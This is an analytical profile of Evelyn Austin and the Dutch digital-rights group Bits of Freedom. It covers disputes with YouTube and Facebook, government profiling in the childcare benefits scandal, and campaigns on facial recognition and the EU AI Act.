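# Evelyn Austin and Bits of Freedom on AI, surveillance and the power of technology companies

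## Austin's career and first disputes with platforms, 2014 to 2019

Evelyn Austin is the executive director of Bits of Freedom, a Dutch non-governmental organisation that campaigns for privacy and freedom of communication online. Austin joined the staff in December 2014 and became director on 23 September 2019. Since then the group has campaigned on facial recognition and government algorithms. Such algorithms became a national concern with the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. In 2025 Bits of Freedom took Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to court. NL Times reported that October that the judge had ordered Meta to let users switch off algorithmic timelines.

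Much of this work concerns profiling, which means using data about people to predict their behaviour or sort them into groups, often to decide how to treat them. A tax office profiles parents when it scores their likelihood of committing fraud. A social media company profiles its users when it predicts from their activity who will respond to a nationalist advertisement, and sells access to that group. Bits of Freedom's *Vacature* (2026), a job advertisement for a policy officer on privacy and AI, describes the profiling advertising industry as the financial engine of Big Tech's manipulation.

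Two European Union laws come up repeatedly in Austin's later work. The AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others according to their risk. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets duties for online platforms, with stricter ones for the largest. Neither law existed in 2018 and 2019, when Austin first challenged YouTube and Facebook.

### Bits of Freedom before Austin

Bits of Freedom dates from 1999. It helped found European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of digital-rights groups, and remains an active member.

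Bits of Freedom's first period of operation ended in 2006. The Dutch IT magazine Computable reported that the office would close on 1 September, mainly because two permanent employees, Sjoera Nas and Maurice Wessling, were leaving. Nas was moving to the Dutch data protection authority. Uncertain funding was the other difficulty. The group relied on donations from individuals and from companies such as the internet provider XS4ALL, and had never wanted a government subsidy. The foundation formally continued to exist so that volunteers could keep presenting the Big Brother Awards, an annual prize for serious violations of privacy.

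Bits of Freedom reopened in 2009 and still refuses government money. Its *Annual report 2025* states that it also refuses money from Big Tech, and that the rule is meant to protect its independence from the bodies it most often criticises or sues. Its income comes from thousands of individual donors, dozens of corporate donors, grants and project funding. The risk of such a rule was clear in 2006, when unreliable donations and two departures were enough to shut the office. The organisation is sturdier now, with about 19 people on the team in October 2026.

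### From Mediamatic to "movement builder"

Austin came to digital rights from the arts. According to Bits of Freedom's *Evelyn Austin our new Director from 23 September 2019* (2019), Austin had been a curator and head of communications at Mediamatic, an institute that studies how art, society and new technology relate, and an editor of the academic journal *Kunstlicht*. Austin also sat on an advisory board for digital culture grants at the Stimuleringsfonds, a Dutch culture fund. CPDP's *Evelyn Austin*, a speaker biography from a privacy and data protection conference, adds that Austin co-founded The Hmm, a platform for internet cultures. Austin was its business lead and joint creative lead until being appointed director of Bits of Freedom in 2019, so this work overlapped with Austin's early years at Bits of Freedom.

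Austin started at Bits of Freedom on 16 December 2014. The Big Brother Awards took place that day in Amsterdam's city theatre, with a live appearance by Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor who had exposed mass surveillance the year before.

Austin's next job was "movement builder", and much of it involved organising. Austin ran three editions of the Big Brother Awards, produced and hosted a podcast called *Insert User*, raised money for projects, and in 2018 got Bits of Freedom a place at all fourteen Dutch Liberation Day festivals. The board credited Austin's initiative with the volunteer group's growth to 750 people and the first local chapters. This is an employer's praise for a new director, though the numbers are specific. Austin also worked on freedom of communication, which led to the disputes with YouTube and Facebook.

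### YouTube and Women on Waves

Women on Waves is a Dutch non-profit that uses ships and drones to provide abortions and other sexual health services. Its sister organisation, Women on Web, gives women around the world information about abortion with medicines. Both had YouTube channels with animations that explained how to use those medicines safely. Austin wrote about the channels in Bits of Freedom's *Women on Waves’ three YouTube suspensions this year* (2018), which EDRi republished under her name as *Women on Waves* (2018).

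YouTube removed both channels in January 2018. By Austin's account, the company cited a violation of its "community guidelines" without giving specifics. The two groups appealed, heard nothing, and then issued a press release, after which YouTube restored the accounts. Austin took this to mean that publicity had worked where the appeal had not. But the appeal may have succeeded by itself, since Women on Waves' *YouTube censors lifesaving abortion information* (2018) dates the removal to 15 January and the return of the channels to the following afternoon. The same statement reports that another abortion rights group's account was still blocked when the two channels came back, which fits Austin's reading.

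In April YouTube suspended Women on Waves again, for the same stated reason, although the group had uploaded nothing since January. The suspension took videos in a dozen languages offline thirty days before Ireland's referendum on abortion. According to Austin, tweets at YouTube and its chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, seem to have prompted the company to review the account this time. YouTube concluded that the account did not violate its guidelines and restored it, along with Women on Web's account.

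The events of June are the best evidence in the case because YouTube's formal decision can be compared with what happened after Bits of Freedom stepped in. On 15 June YouTube took down a video by Women on Web, and soon afterwards the group's whole account. Women on Web appealed on 16 June, and YouTube rejected the appeal on 18 June. Bits of Freedom, which had a contact at the company, then approached YouTube's Dutch office, and the account was back on 20 June.

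Other groups had similar trouble. Devex's *How social media censorship is impacting sexual health* reports that Ipas, a reproductive health organisation, filed six appeals after losing its YouTube channel. YouTube rejected all of them, some within minutes, and Ipas recovered the channel only when a partner helped it reach someone inside the company.

Bits of Freedom and the two abortion groups had already asked YouTube Netherlands in May how and why the accounts had been flagged, and how YouTube had decided to restore them. The company replied that this was internal information. When they pressed, it said that it takes down so much content every day that mistakes are bound to happen. That may well be true, but it does not explain why the same accounts kept going down after YouTube had cleared them. Nobody outside the company knows the cause. Hostile users could have reported the videos, a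 filter could have caught them, or moderators could have misread the rules. Austin's evidence shows that the procedure failed repeatedly, but it cannot show whether YouTube was biased against the subject.

Austin's conclusion was more about power than abortion. Women on Waves got its accounts back because it knew journalists and had prominent followers, and Austin argued that such a remedy "can't, and shouldn't, be relied on" for everyone else. In Austin's view, users had become passive participants in a game of Russian roulette. Austin granted that YouTube is a company, not the open internet, and that it decides what to carry. Its errors would matter less if people had somewhere else to go, but YouTube was the one site they visited to look for video. In many countries, telecom providers had also agreed not to charge for traffic to YouTube, and in many it was much safer to visit youtube.com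 than the Women on Waves website.

The article's headline was that "we can't let internet companies police our speech". In the text, Austin made the smaller demand that YouTube give more meaningful insight into how it moderates. Austin did not propose in the article that a court or regulator take over the decisions, or that the company be broken up.

Austin's colleague at Bits of Freedom, Rejo Zenger, went further that autumn, after YouTube blocked Women on Waves for a fourth time while the current affairs programme *Nieuwsuur* was interviewing the group about the earlier suspensions. In EDRi's *ENDitorial* (2018), Zenger argued that better procedures would at best prevent the most obvious mistakes, because some viewer will always object to a video about sex or drugs. The only solution Zenger saw was to have several platforms, each with its own rules and audience, so that a badly treated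 user could leave. Austin's remedy was openness about moderation, which helps people who have to stay on YouTube. Competition helps them only if their viewers move too, and a group that wants to reach women who have never heard of it needs the site where those women already search.

### Facebook and the Dutch parliament

Dutch politicians had been worried about political advertising on Facebook for some time before the dispute with the company began. According to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch TV programme claims Facebook accepted fake news election ads* (2018), researchers for the programme *Brandpunt+* made a fake account in the autumn of 2018 and submitted invented advertisements to run on the day of the provincial elections in March 2019. Some of the advertisements claimed that ballot boxes were closed. The researchers said that Facebook accepted all but one of the advertisements.

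Parliament then asked the government to press Facebook for more openness. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch MPs call for transparency on Facebook political advertising* (2019) reported that only two parties opposed the motion. Facebook promised new rules and tools for countries with important elections that year, but they would not come in time for the March vote. The interior minister, Kajsa Ollongren, told parliament that Facebook could not guarantee transparency about political advertisements by then, according to NL Times' *Facebook can only guarantee political ad transparency after Senate election* (2019). MPs had asked for clear labels on these advertisements and a searchable library of them.

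On 15 May 2019, Facebook's head of public policy for the Netherlands assured members at a round table in the House of Representatives that the company had taken measures against election manipulation and that political advertisers now had to live in the country where they advertised.

Austin (2019), in *Facebook lies to Dutch Parliament about election manipulation*, described how Bits of Freedom tested this. Working from Germany with a German account, the group created a new Facebook page and posted a political meme already familiar in the Netherlands. It paid Facebook from a German bank account to show the meme to Dutch voters, and nothing stopped the purchase. The group then tried the reverse, using a Dutch account, a Dutch bank account and a connection from the Netherlands to buy an advertisement aimed at German voters interested in the Christian Democratic Union and the far-right Alternative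 for Germany. Facebook allowed this too. The group had copied the kind of post and the method of advertising that the Leave campaign, among others, had used in the United Kingdom.

The German purchase is also an example of profiling. Without knowing any voter's name, an advertiser can choose a country and some interests, and Facebook finds the people who fit those categories according to its data. In this case, Facebook's software suggested widening the audience to include people interested in "nationalism" and "military".

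Facebook had told parliament that only residents could place political advertisements. A purchase from abroad in each direction is enough to show that this was false in practice, but not that the Facebook employee knew it was false, as the word "lies" in the headline implies. Facebook may have had such a rule and failed to apply it, perhaps because nothing marked a meme on a new page as political. The test also did not measure how much foreign political advertising was reaching Dutch voters. The board of Bits of Freedom later wrote that Austin had "proved that Facebook lied", but it would be safer to say that Austin proved Facebook had misled parliament, whether or not anyone meant to.

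Austin's article contains no reply from Facebook to the test, so the company's side consists of the assurance it had given on 15 May.

Austin said Facebook had shown "a complete disregard for our democracy, freedom of expression, and privacy", and Bits of Freedom called on the House to act. Two politicians responded on *Nieuwsuur* on 20 May. Lodewijk Asscher, the Labour leader, said that Facebook's promises kept proving worthless. Kees Verhoeven, an MP for the liberal party D66, said it was time to stop relying on self-regulation and start regulating.

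This was a tougher position than Austin had taken eleven months earlier in the 2018 article on YouTube, when Austin asked the company to explain itself. By May 2019, a company had given a parliament an explanation that failed a simple test. More openness is of limited use if nobody can compel or check it, and Austin now turned to lawmakers. Neither text proposes a specific law.

### The directorship

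Four months later Austin became director. The board had begun recruiting at the start of 2019 to replace Hans de Zwart, who had been director for six years, and said it had several very strong candidates. It attributed its choice to Austin's vision, financial insight and care for personnel matters, and cited the YouTube and Facebook cases among Austin's achievements. De Zwart stayed until 1 January 2020 to hand over the work.

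Austin became director in 2019 and ran the organisation alone for a little over five years. At the end of 2024, Bits of Freedom announced that it would split the job in two. In the announcement, written in the first person, Austin said it had been clear from the start that the role would have to change at some point. The group had just hired its fifteenth employee and planned to grow to about 23 by 2027. An executive director would take charge of external strategy and a managing director of internal strategy.

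Austin had reasons besides growth for wanting two directors. Austin expected the organisation to depend less on one person and cope better with unforeseen events. Each director would have an equal to test ideas on, and staff would find it easier to question the management and hold it to account. Austin also wanted posts that a wider range of people could take on, with a 36-hour week "in theory and in practice". These were hopes, written down before anyone had tried the arrangement. But the organisation had once closed when two people left, which gives some support to the concern about dependence.

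Nico Voskamp became Bits of Freedom's first managing director on 1 February 2025. Voskamp had been responsible for partnerships and development at the group and had written a master's thesis on algorithmic decision-making. Austin remained executive director.

Austin still held that post on 9 October 2026, when Bits of Freedom published a job advertisement listing Austin as *algemeen directeur*, the Dutch title for the executive director, and Voskamp as *zakelijk directeur*. No announcement of a departure or a successor has come to light. The new policy officer for privacy and AI will report directly to the executive director.

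## Government algorithms and the childcare benefits scandal, 2020 to 2026

When Austin took over as director, The Hague District Court was considering whether the state could lawfully use an algorithm to look for welfare fraud by linking its files on citizens. The court ruled against the state in February 2020. Within a year the cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which a different algorithm had helped to choose which parents to investigate. Bits of Freedom has campaigned against government profiling ever since, though its arguments have come almost entirely from Austin's colleagues or from the organisation as a whole.

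### SyRI and the 2020 judgment

SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a government system for flagging possible welfare fraud. Agencies such as the tax authority and the UWV, which pays unemployment and disability benefits, pooled data they already held on the residents of an area. Software compared the combined data with a risk model and flagged the people who fitted it, so an investigator could look more closely. The law allowed seventeen categories of data, including work, taxes, fines, property, debts, education, benefits and health insurance.

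De Vries (2021) recounts in *Algoritmes en lokale overheden* that a group of privacy campaigners sued the state over SyRI in 2018. The court found that SyRI breached the right to respect for private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, even from the judges, and nobody had to tell residents that the system had processed their data. Outsiders therefore knew too little about SyRI to check it, and the court thought it might discriminate against people or stigmatise them.

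The court did not find that SyRI had discriminated, and could hardly have done so without seeing the model. It also accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, which left the government free to try again with a more open system. In April 2020, Tamara van Ark, the state secretary for social affairs, announced that the government would stop using SyRI.

### How the tax authority scored parents

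In 2013 the tax authority introduced a "risk classification model" to find incorrect and fraudulent claims for childcare benefit. More is known about this model than about most such systems, because the Dutch data protection authority and a parliamentary committee documented part of it. Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), which answers questions about the organisation's report on the scandal, explains how the model worked.

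The developers compared examples of correct and incorrect claims to find out what distinguished them. This produced a list of risk factors, which included Dutch citizenship. Each new claim received points for each factor, and the points added up to a risk score. Officials investigated the parents with high scores but were not told why the scores were high.

In this example, the numbers and all the factors except citizenship are invented. Suppose officials investigate every claim that scores 60 or more.

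| Risk factor | Parent A | Parent B |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 25 | 25 |
| Many hours of childcare | 20 | 20 |
| Not a Dutch citizen | 0 | 20 |
| **Risk score** | **45** | **65** |

The two parents have the same income and have made the same claim, but only Parent B faces an investigation. The official sees a high-risk case and cannot tell that citizenship was the deciding factor. Parent B cannot object to the points either. According to Amnesty, parents' files contained nothing about how or why the system had selected them.

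The training step can go wrong even if nobody intends it to. In another invented example, Dutch parents and foreign parents each submit 1,000 claims, and exactly 10 per cent of the claims in each group contain a mistake. If officials check 100 of the Dutch claims and 300 of the foreign ones, they will find about 10 mistakes in the first group and 30 in the second. If every unchecked claim then enters the training data as "correct", software trained on that data will rate foreign parents as three times as likely to make a mistake. Nobody has shown that the tax authority's data had this flaw. But any such model is trained on the mistakes that officials found, which depend on which claims they checked, and many of those mistakes may have been honest ones.

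The data protection authority concluded that the tax authority had processed nationality unlawfully and discriminated on that basis. It could not establish whether the tax authority had used data on ethnicity. Amnesty still called the practice ethnic profiling because it interprets human rights treaties as including nationality in ethnicity.

The consequences for families could last for years. Heikkila, a journalist at Politico, described Leysner, a student with three children under six who received a bill for more than €100,000. Leysner dealt with the affair for nine years and went through depression, burnout and a separation in that time.

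Amnesty blames the scandal on a combination of strict rules, harsh interpretations of the law and relentless debt collection, with risk profiling as one mistake among several. For example, the tax authority could automatically label parents as guilty of "intent or gross negligence" because they had received more than €10,000 in benefits or had to repay more than €3,000. This hit poorer households hardest, since they receive the largest benefits. White Dutch parents were also among the victims, and Amnesty does not know how many people the model selected. A ban on profiling would have removed a discriminatory way of selecting parents for investigation, but parents selected in other ways would still have faced the same rules.

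### Austin on expertise in government

Austin's only known comment on this subject appears in *Who Speaks?*, a publication by the Royal Academy of Art in The Hague (KABK) about a 2020 student project on AI and democracy. Four students spoke with Austin and report one point from the conversation, that Dutch democracy suffers from a fundamental lack of expert knowledge in the government.

In their chapter, the students also make their own argument about SyRI. They argue that the government holds more data on people who need welfare, so a system like SyRI is more likely to pick them out. No interview, speech or op-ed in which Austin discusses SyRI or the benefits scandal has been found in *NRC*, *Het Parool*, *Dagblad van het Noorden* or elsewhere.

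A lack of expertise could explain why officials trusted a score and why parliament did not catch the problem sooner. It explains the use of nationality less convincingly, because people can see what is wrong with adding points to foreigners' scores without understanding machine learning.

### From checkable decisions to an end to profiling

Bits of Freedom made a similar point about responsibility in EDRi's *We want more than “symbolic” gestures in response to discriminatory algorithms* (2021). Politicians were blaming "the system" for what had happened to over 26,000 families, and the organisation replied that people had programmed the system and chosen the discriminatory criteria. It also said that parents who asked for their files had received page after page of blacked-out text. At that point, it demanded that the government prohibit *discriminatory* algorithms and develop legislation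 on AI.

*Artificial intelligence* sets out Bits of Freedom's general position on decisions that software makes wholly or in part. The organisation holds that people have a right to know the basis for a decision that affects them. The decision should always be explainable, and people should be able to verify how it was made and whether it was lawful. Bits of Freedom also wants close supervision by a regulator with enough resources to act. Under these rules, Parent B in the example could have found out about the 20 points and challenged them.

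Explanations do not solve everything, because the data may reflect past injustice. Bits of Freedom argues that statistics record what happened but not why. Crime figures in which some migrant groups appear more often do not show ethnic profiling by the police, and education figures do not show that children from lower social classes or with a migration background are often referred to a secondary school below their level. Software that learns from such figures will treat the results of this unfairness as facts about the people who suffered it.

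Nadia Benaissa, a lawyer and policy adviser at Bits of Freedom, brought this argument to the data protection authority in June 2023. The paper, Bits of Freedom (2023), gives the example of women's participation in the labour market, where the figures look different once one knows about pregnancy discrimination. Benaissa argued that if people feed the data into a system without that context, the underlying problems will logically get worse.

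This is a good argument against treating data as neutral. By itself it does not show that every use of profiling is unfair, since developers could in principle correct for distortions in the data. But they would first have to identify and measure those distortions, and the organisation that collected the data is not always well placed to do that.

Policing is a difficult case because the police produce much of the data that crime prediction systems learn from. If officers patrol one neighbourhood more than another, they will record more offences there, and a system trained on those records will direct them back there. In its answers on the benefits scandal, Amnesty also mentions a project in Roermond, where police attempts to predict crime led to automated ethnic profiling.

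The prosecution service has also used predictions about individuals. In a parliamentary debate published on the website of the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, one speaker criticised Preselect Recidive, an algorithm that estimates how likely a young person is to reoffend. The speaker said that it makes many errors, yet could determine whether a young person is referred to Halt, which deals with minor youth offences, or prosecuted, which may leave them with a criminal record. The speaker added that the young people are not told the algorithm exists. In April 2025, Amnesty International and Bits of Freedom argued in *Reactie Amnesty International Nederland en Bits of Freedom* (2025) that risk profiling in crime-fighting falls under the AI Act's bans.

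In *Only social algorithms in the social domain* (2025), Bits of Freedom promised a broader campaign as part of a three-year strategy. The organisation would research municipal algorithms and campaign with citizens to make municipalities drop the unsafe ones. It was responding to another discovery at the tax authority, whose Risk Analysis Model had violated privacy law for twenty years. The authority had switched the model off just before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, but employees could still access some of the information.

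That November, Bits of Freedom's *AVG Onderzoek* (2025) concluded that municipalities were very unwise to use algorithms while they did not meet the basic requirements of privacy law. A municipality in that position does not know whether its data are correct or up to date, and a carefully designed model will not help if they are wrong.

The tax authority was also one of five nominees for the 2025 Big Brother Awards, for its unlawful use of algorithms. The others were Microsoft, the police, the association of Dutch municipalities and Clinical Diagnostics, a laboratory that had kept quiet about a data leak. The tax authority won the expert prize, which a jury of four awards separately from the public vote. According to Bits of Freedom's *Expertprijs Big Brother Awards 2025* (2025), the jury chose the tax authority because it still used about a hundred algorithms, many of them for risk profiling,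 even though it knew the regulator had marked half as possibly discriminatory.

To the jury this looked like malicious intent, a stronger charge than the facts support. "Possibly discriminatory" means that whether the algorithms discriminate still has to be investigated, and the jury went too far in treating it as equivalent to "unlawful". Its better point was that an organisation with this history should have found out before using the algorithms on every taxpayer.

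In the spring of 2026 several bodies asked the government to stop its data-driven profiling. One was the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, a state commission that the government had set up after the benefits scandal. Its *Principes voor profilering* (2026), published on 7 May, called profiling a normative choice with serious consequences for citizens and recommended that the government end data-driven profiling in its current form. The commission did not object to data analysis in general, which it said could help to map inequality, for instance, if the people concerned gave explicit consent.

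On 3 June, in *De overheid moet stoppen met profileringsalgoritmen* (Benaissa and Dallinga, 2026), Bits of Freedom called on the government to stop using profiling algorithms. Alice Dallinga, an action researcher at the organisation, does research together with the people affected. In 2021, Bits of Freedom had asked only for a ban on discriminatory algorithms. Such a ban requires someone to prove discrimination in each system, usually after the harm has occurred and often without access to the model. Ending profiling would spare citizens that burden, but the government would also lose any systems that work fairly.

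A week later, Amnesty International's *Global* (2026), a press release for a new report, called for a ban on risk profiling in law enforcement, social security and migration. Meanwhile, in Bits of Freedom's *Open Kaart Overheid* (2026), Dallinga invited twenty people to a workshop in August, where they would use text, fabric, drawings or thread to map what government profiling had done to them. The organisation planned to collect the maps in an atlas and use it in the campaign.

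### The case for risk selection

The government wants to keep these tools. Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), a letter from the interior ministry to parliament on 12 June, defends them on practical grounds. Agencies handle enormous numbers of files with few people to examine them, and risk selection helps them decide which files need attention. The largest agencies consider it essential for the speed and quality of their services. The ministry also says that the software does not reject anyone, because an employee always examines the file before the agency takes a decision with legal consequences.

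The GDPR prohibits decisions with serious consequences that rest solely on automated processing. In 2024 the data protection authority advised that risk selection falls outside this prohibition if agencies meet five conditions. They must investigate and address discrimination beforehand, test for it periodically, and make sure that legal consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention. The selection must have no other significant effects on the person. If a decision follows, the person must be able to know about the selection.

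Fairness is another argument for using models, because a model applies the same rules to every claim, while two inspectors may treat the same claim differently. People discriminate without software, too. In October 2026, EenVandaag's *Nationaal coördinator over racisme bij UWV* (2026) reported, based on an investigation with the newspaper *AD*, that racism and ethnic profiling were part of the culture in the UWV's enforcement department. If such a department would rely on intuition without a model, abolishing the model may make things worse. An auditor can at least run a model on thousands of files and compare the results for different groups.

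But the UWV case also casts doubt on human intervention, the government's main safeguard. A prejudiced official will not correct a prejudiced score. Officials also reviewed cases in the benefits scandal, but they did not know what they were supposed to correct. The ministry says an employee always examines the file, but it bases this on a study that relied on the agencies' own reports. It acknowledges that the study was limited and that its findings do not hold for all agencies.

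Random checks would avoid the prejudice of both, though they would catch fewer errors for the same amount of work. Agencies could also select on a problem in the claim itself, such as an invoice that does not match. The ministry notes that the line between ordinary selection and selection with profiling is sometimes hard to draw in practice, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants a ban. Selecting on a mismatched invoice is clearly ordinary selection and selecting on nationality is clearly profiling, but postcode, income and level of education are harder to place. The state commission warned in its final report that filtering on these characteristics can introduce a forbidden distinction, as Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026) reported. The commission's example was DUO, the student finance agency, whose search for fraud with grants for students living away from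 home had mainly targeted students with a migration background.

### Remedies and the critics' reply

The government's best-known remedy is the algorithm register, a public website launched in December 2022 where public bodies describe the algorithms they use. Amnesty International (2023) argued that the register should be mandatory and complete. In a later letter published by the Eerste Kamer, a minister told parliament that the ministry "encourages" public bodies to publish their algorithms. Registration was still voluntary at that point, and agencies have an incentive to leave out algorithms that would embarrass them.

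A register entry also does not tell citizens that an algorithm selected them. In a motion recorded in Tweede Kamer's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid* (2025), Parliament asked the government to tell people whenever risk selection had preceded a decision about them. More than a year later, the agencies in the ministry's study still did not mention risk selection in their decisions, although some were working to change this.

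The ministry concedes that discrimination is an "inherent risk" of tools meant to distinguish between files, and that agencies have taken only the first steps towards structural testing for it. It is supporting a scan for unequal selection and a technical standard for bias tests. The NPD, a network of public service agencies that commissioned the study, accepts the regulator's five conditions but says its members need time to meet them. The ministry and Bits of Freedom agree that the safeguards are unfinished, but the ministry wants to complete them while the tools remain in use and Bits of Freedom wants agencies to stop using the tools.

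The remaining remedy is supervision by the data protection authority. It has a multi-year oversight programme at the tax authority that covers risk selection, and it can intervene after complaints. Geert Potjewijd became the data protection authority's chair in July 2026, and Amnesty International and Bits of Freedom asked him for more enforcement in their *Welkomstbrief aan de nieuwe voorzitter van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2026). According to the letter, the police had admitted several times in legal proceedings that they had processed data unlawfully, yet they had not deleted the records or changed their methods.

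The two organisations wrote that the time for raising awareness was over because public bodies knew their legal obligations and refused to change. Austin had given the art students a different explanation, a lack of expertise. Technical knowledge would help an agency test its models, but an agency that knows it is breaking the law needs a regulator to make it stop.

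## Facial recognition and the EU AI Act, 2020 to 2026

Facial recognition lets an authority or a shop check people who are only walking past, whereas the tax authority profiled people who had applied for something. Bits of Freedom has campaigned against facial recognition since 2020, mainly through two of Austin's colleagues, Lotte Houwing and Nadia Benaissa, and through coalitions with groups abroad. No statement by Austin on facial recognition or the AI Act has come to light, though the monthly newsletter Austin writes for Bits of Freedom would be a likely place for one.

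### How a camera recognises a face

A camera captures a face, and software converts it into a template, a series of numbers that describes its features. The software then calculates how similar this template is to each template on a list and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a set threshold. At Prague airport, police compared travellers' templates with databases of wanted or missing people, according to Biometric Update's *Czechia turns off Prague airport facial recognition system amid legal violations*. Lawyers call this remote biometric identification. AlgorithmWatch's *Face recognition as a Trojan horse* (2025) explains that it can also work with a voice, an iris or a way of walking.

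Somebody has to choose the threshold for a match. In this invented example, 100,000 people pass a camera in a day and ten of them are on the police list.

| Threshold | Wanted people recognised | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 of 10 | 100 | 8% |
| High | 7 of 10 | 10 | 41% |

At the low threshold, the system wrongly flags only one in a thousand innocent passers-by, yet eleven out of twelve alarms are false. Raising the threshold removes most of the false alarms, but the system then misses two more wanted people.

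The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes Christopher Gatlin, who spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit after facial recognition software matched him to the suspect. By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States, and most involved Black people.

Better software would prevent some of these arrests, but it would not answer the campaigners' main objection, because even a flawless system would scan all 100,000 people in the example to find ten. Bits of Freedom's *Biometric surveillance* points out that people have only one face and cannot change it or leave it at home. Greater accuracy also makes it easier for cameras to follow people anywhere once their faces have been linked to their names, and people who know this may feel less free to join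 a protest.

The system could immediately delete the other 99,990 templates, which would help, but the public has to trust the operator to delete them, and the operator can put different people on the list next year.

### Reclaim Your Face

In November 2020 Bits of Freedom and six other groups launched Reclaim Your Face, a campaign to ban biometric mass surveillance. This kind of surveillance captures or analyses the faces or other bodily features of many people at once, often without their knowledge. The other founders were EDRi, Access Now, Hermes Center in Italy, Homo Digitalis in Greece, Iuridicum Remedium (IuRe) in Czechia and the SHARE Foundation in Serbia.

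In February 2021 the coalition started a European Citizens' Initiative, a formal petition for new EU law. If a million people from at least seven member states signed within a year, the European Commission would have to respond. Shortly before the Commission proposed the AI Act that April, EDRi's *Evidence shows a European future that is dystopian* put the number of signatures at 44,000. By May 2022 it had passed 70,000, according to Reclaim Your Face's *Members of the European Parliament* (2022), an open letter from 53 organisations. This was about 7 per cent of the target, and most of the signatures came in the first two months. No final count has been found.

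The campaign had more success with politicians. Sixty-one members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission in April 2021 in support of a ban. Later that year Parliament adopted a report calling for a ban on police processing of biometric data that leads to mass surveillance in public places. The report was not binding, but it showed what Parliament might demand when it negotiated the AI Act.

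In the Netherlands, facial recognition cameras were spreading through supermarkets, companies and football stadiums. On 23 November 2020, Houwing argued on BNR radio for a ban and stricter enforcement. On the same programme, the vice-president of the Dutch data protection authority blamed the spread on misuse of an exception for "substantial public interest". The explanatory memorandum to the Dutch privacy law gives securing a nuclear power plant as an example, so a shop cannot rely on the exception to catch petty thieves. The regulator had sent guidance to the industries concerned but had not promised to act against offenders.

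Bits of Freedom also showed that it could identify and follow people in the street with public webcams and facial recognition software. In Adessium Foundation's *At the push of a button, users see all the photos*, Houwing described how the group had warned about a company that collects photos from across the internet and sells access to them.

Bits of Freedom holds that privacy law already prohibits biometric surveillance in public space, and that the Netherlands needs enforcement rather than new regulation. This seems at odds with a petition for a new law. The position makes sense for supermarkets, which fall under the GDPR. It is weaker for the police, because EU privacy law gives them more leeway, which member states have used differently. A regulator cannot enforce a ban on police use if the law does not clearly include one.

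### From the proposal to the final text

In April 2021 the Commission proposed banning subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, some social scoring and some live facial recognition by police. At the end of that year the Dutch Senate wrote to the Commission with concerns about the bans. Bits of Freedom's *The European Commission does not sufficiently understand the need* (2022) criticised the Commission's reply, mainly because the facial recognition ban would apply only to live identification. Police could still search recorded images and reconstruct where someone had been, and with whom, over months or years. The group considered this a great risk for whistle-blowers and journalists' sources.

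In the open letter of May 2022, which Bits of Freedom signed, the coalition asked Parliament to make the proposed ban cover companies as well as public bodies, include searches of recorded images, and allow no exceptions.

In June 2023 the European Parliament supported a full ban on live biometric surveillance, but it dropped the ban in the final negotiations with the member states, as Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light* reports. After three days of talks in December 2023, the negotiators agreed to let police use the technology under conditions. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

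The final text contained more bans than the proposal. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) credits EDRi and similar groups with an important role in protecting fundamental rights during the legislative process. The table lists the eight original bans, taken from Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, and two that the EU added in 2026.

| Article 5 bans AI for | Main limits |
|---|---|
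| Manipulating or deceiving people | Only if it distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm |
| Exploiting age, disability or a social or economic situation | The same |
| Social scoring | Only if the resulting treatment is disproportionate, unjustified or in an unrelated context |
| Predicting whether a person will commit a crime | Only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
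| Building face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | No listed exception |
| Inferring emotions at work and in education | Medical and safety uses remain legal, as do other settings |
| Inferring race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data | Does not cover labelling lawfully acquired datasets or certain police uses |
| Live remote biometric identification by police in public places | Three exceptions |
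| Making realistic intimate images of identifiable people without consent | Providers are liable only if this is the system's purpose, or is foreseeable and safeguards are inadequate |
| Making child sexual abuse material | The same |

The AI Act's ban on crime prediction applies to assessments based "solely" on profiling, so a police force can argue that its system falls outside the ban because it also uses one other kind of fact. The ban on live identification covers only law enforcement, so oversight of supermarkets that use it falls to the data protection authority.

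### What the police may still do

Police may use live facial recognition to look for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and to prevent an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to find a suspect if the Act lists the offence and the maximum sentence is at least four years.

A member state must first pass a law that permits such use, though it may make that law stricter than the Act or choose not to pass one. The police must assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the system and look only for specific people. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, the police can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete everything if approval is refused. They may not make a decision that harms someone solely because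 the system reported a match.

The rules for recorded images are looser. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the police have up to 48 hours to request approval for a targeted search. They need no approval for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on verifiable facts linked to the offence. If a camera has filmed a thief, for example, an officer may run the picture through a database to get a name. The rules do not limit searches to a list of serious crimes or set a minimum sentence. The search must still be strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence, and the police may not search without any link to a crime, a threat or a missing person.

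In recital 33 of the Act, lawmakers argued for the exceptions for live facial recognition on the grounds that, in a few narrowly defined situations, the public interest in finding a victim or stopping an attack outweighs the risks. This is hard to dismiss when the person being sought is an abducted child. The Commission had also told the Dutch Senate that police in every member state should work under the same rules, and Bits of Freedom conceded that this argument had some merit. Other benefits in the Commission's reply, such as recognising emotions for blind people or warning drowsy drivers, are unrelated to finding suspects.

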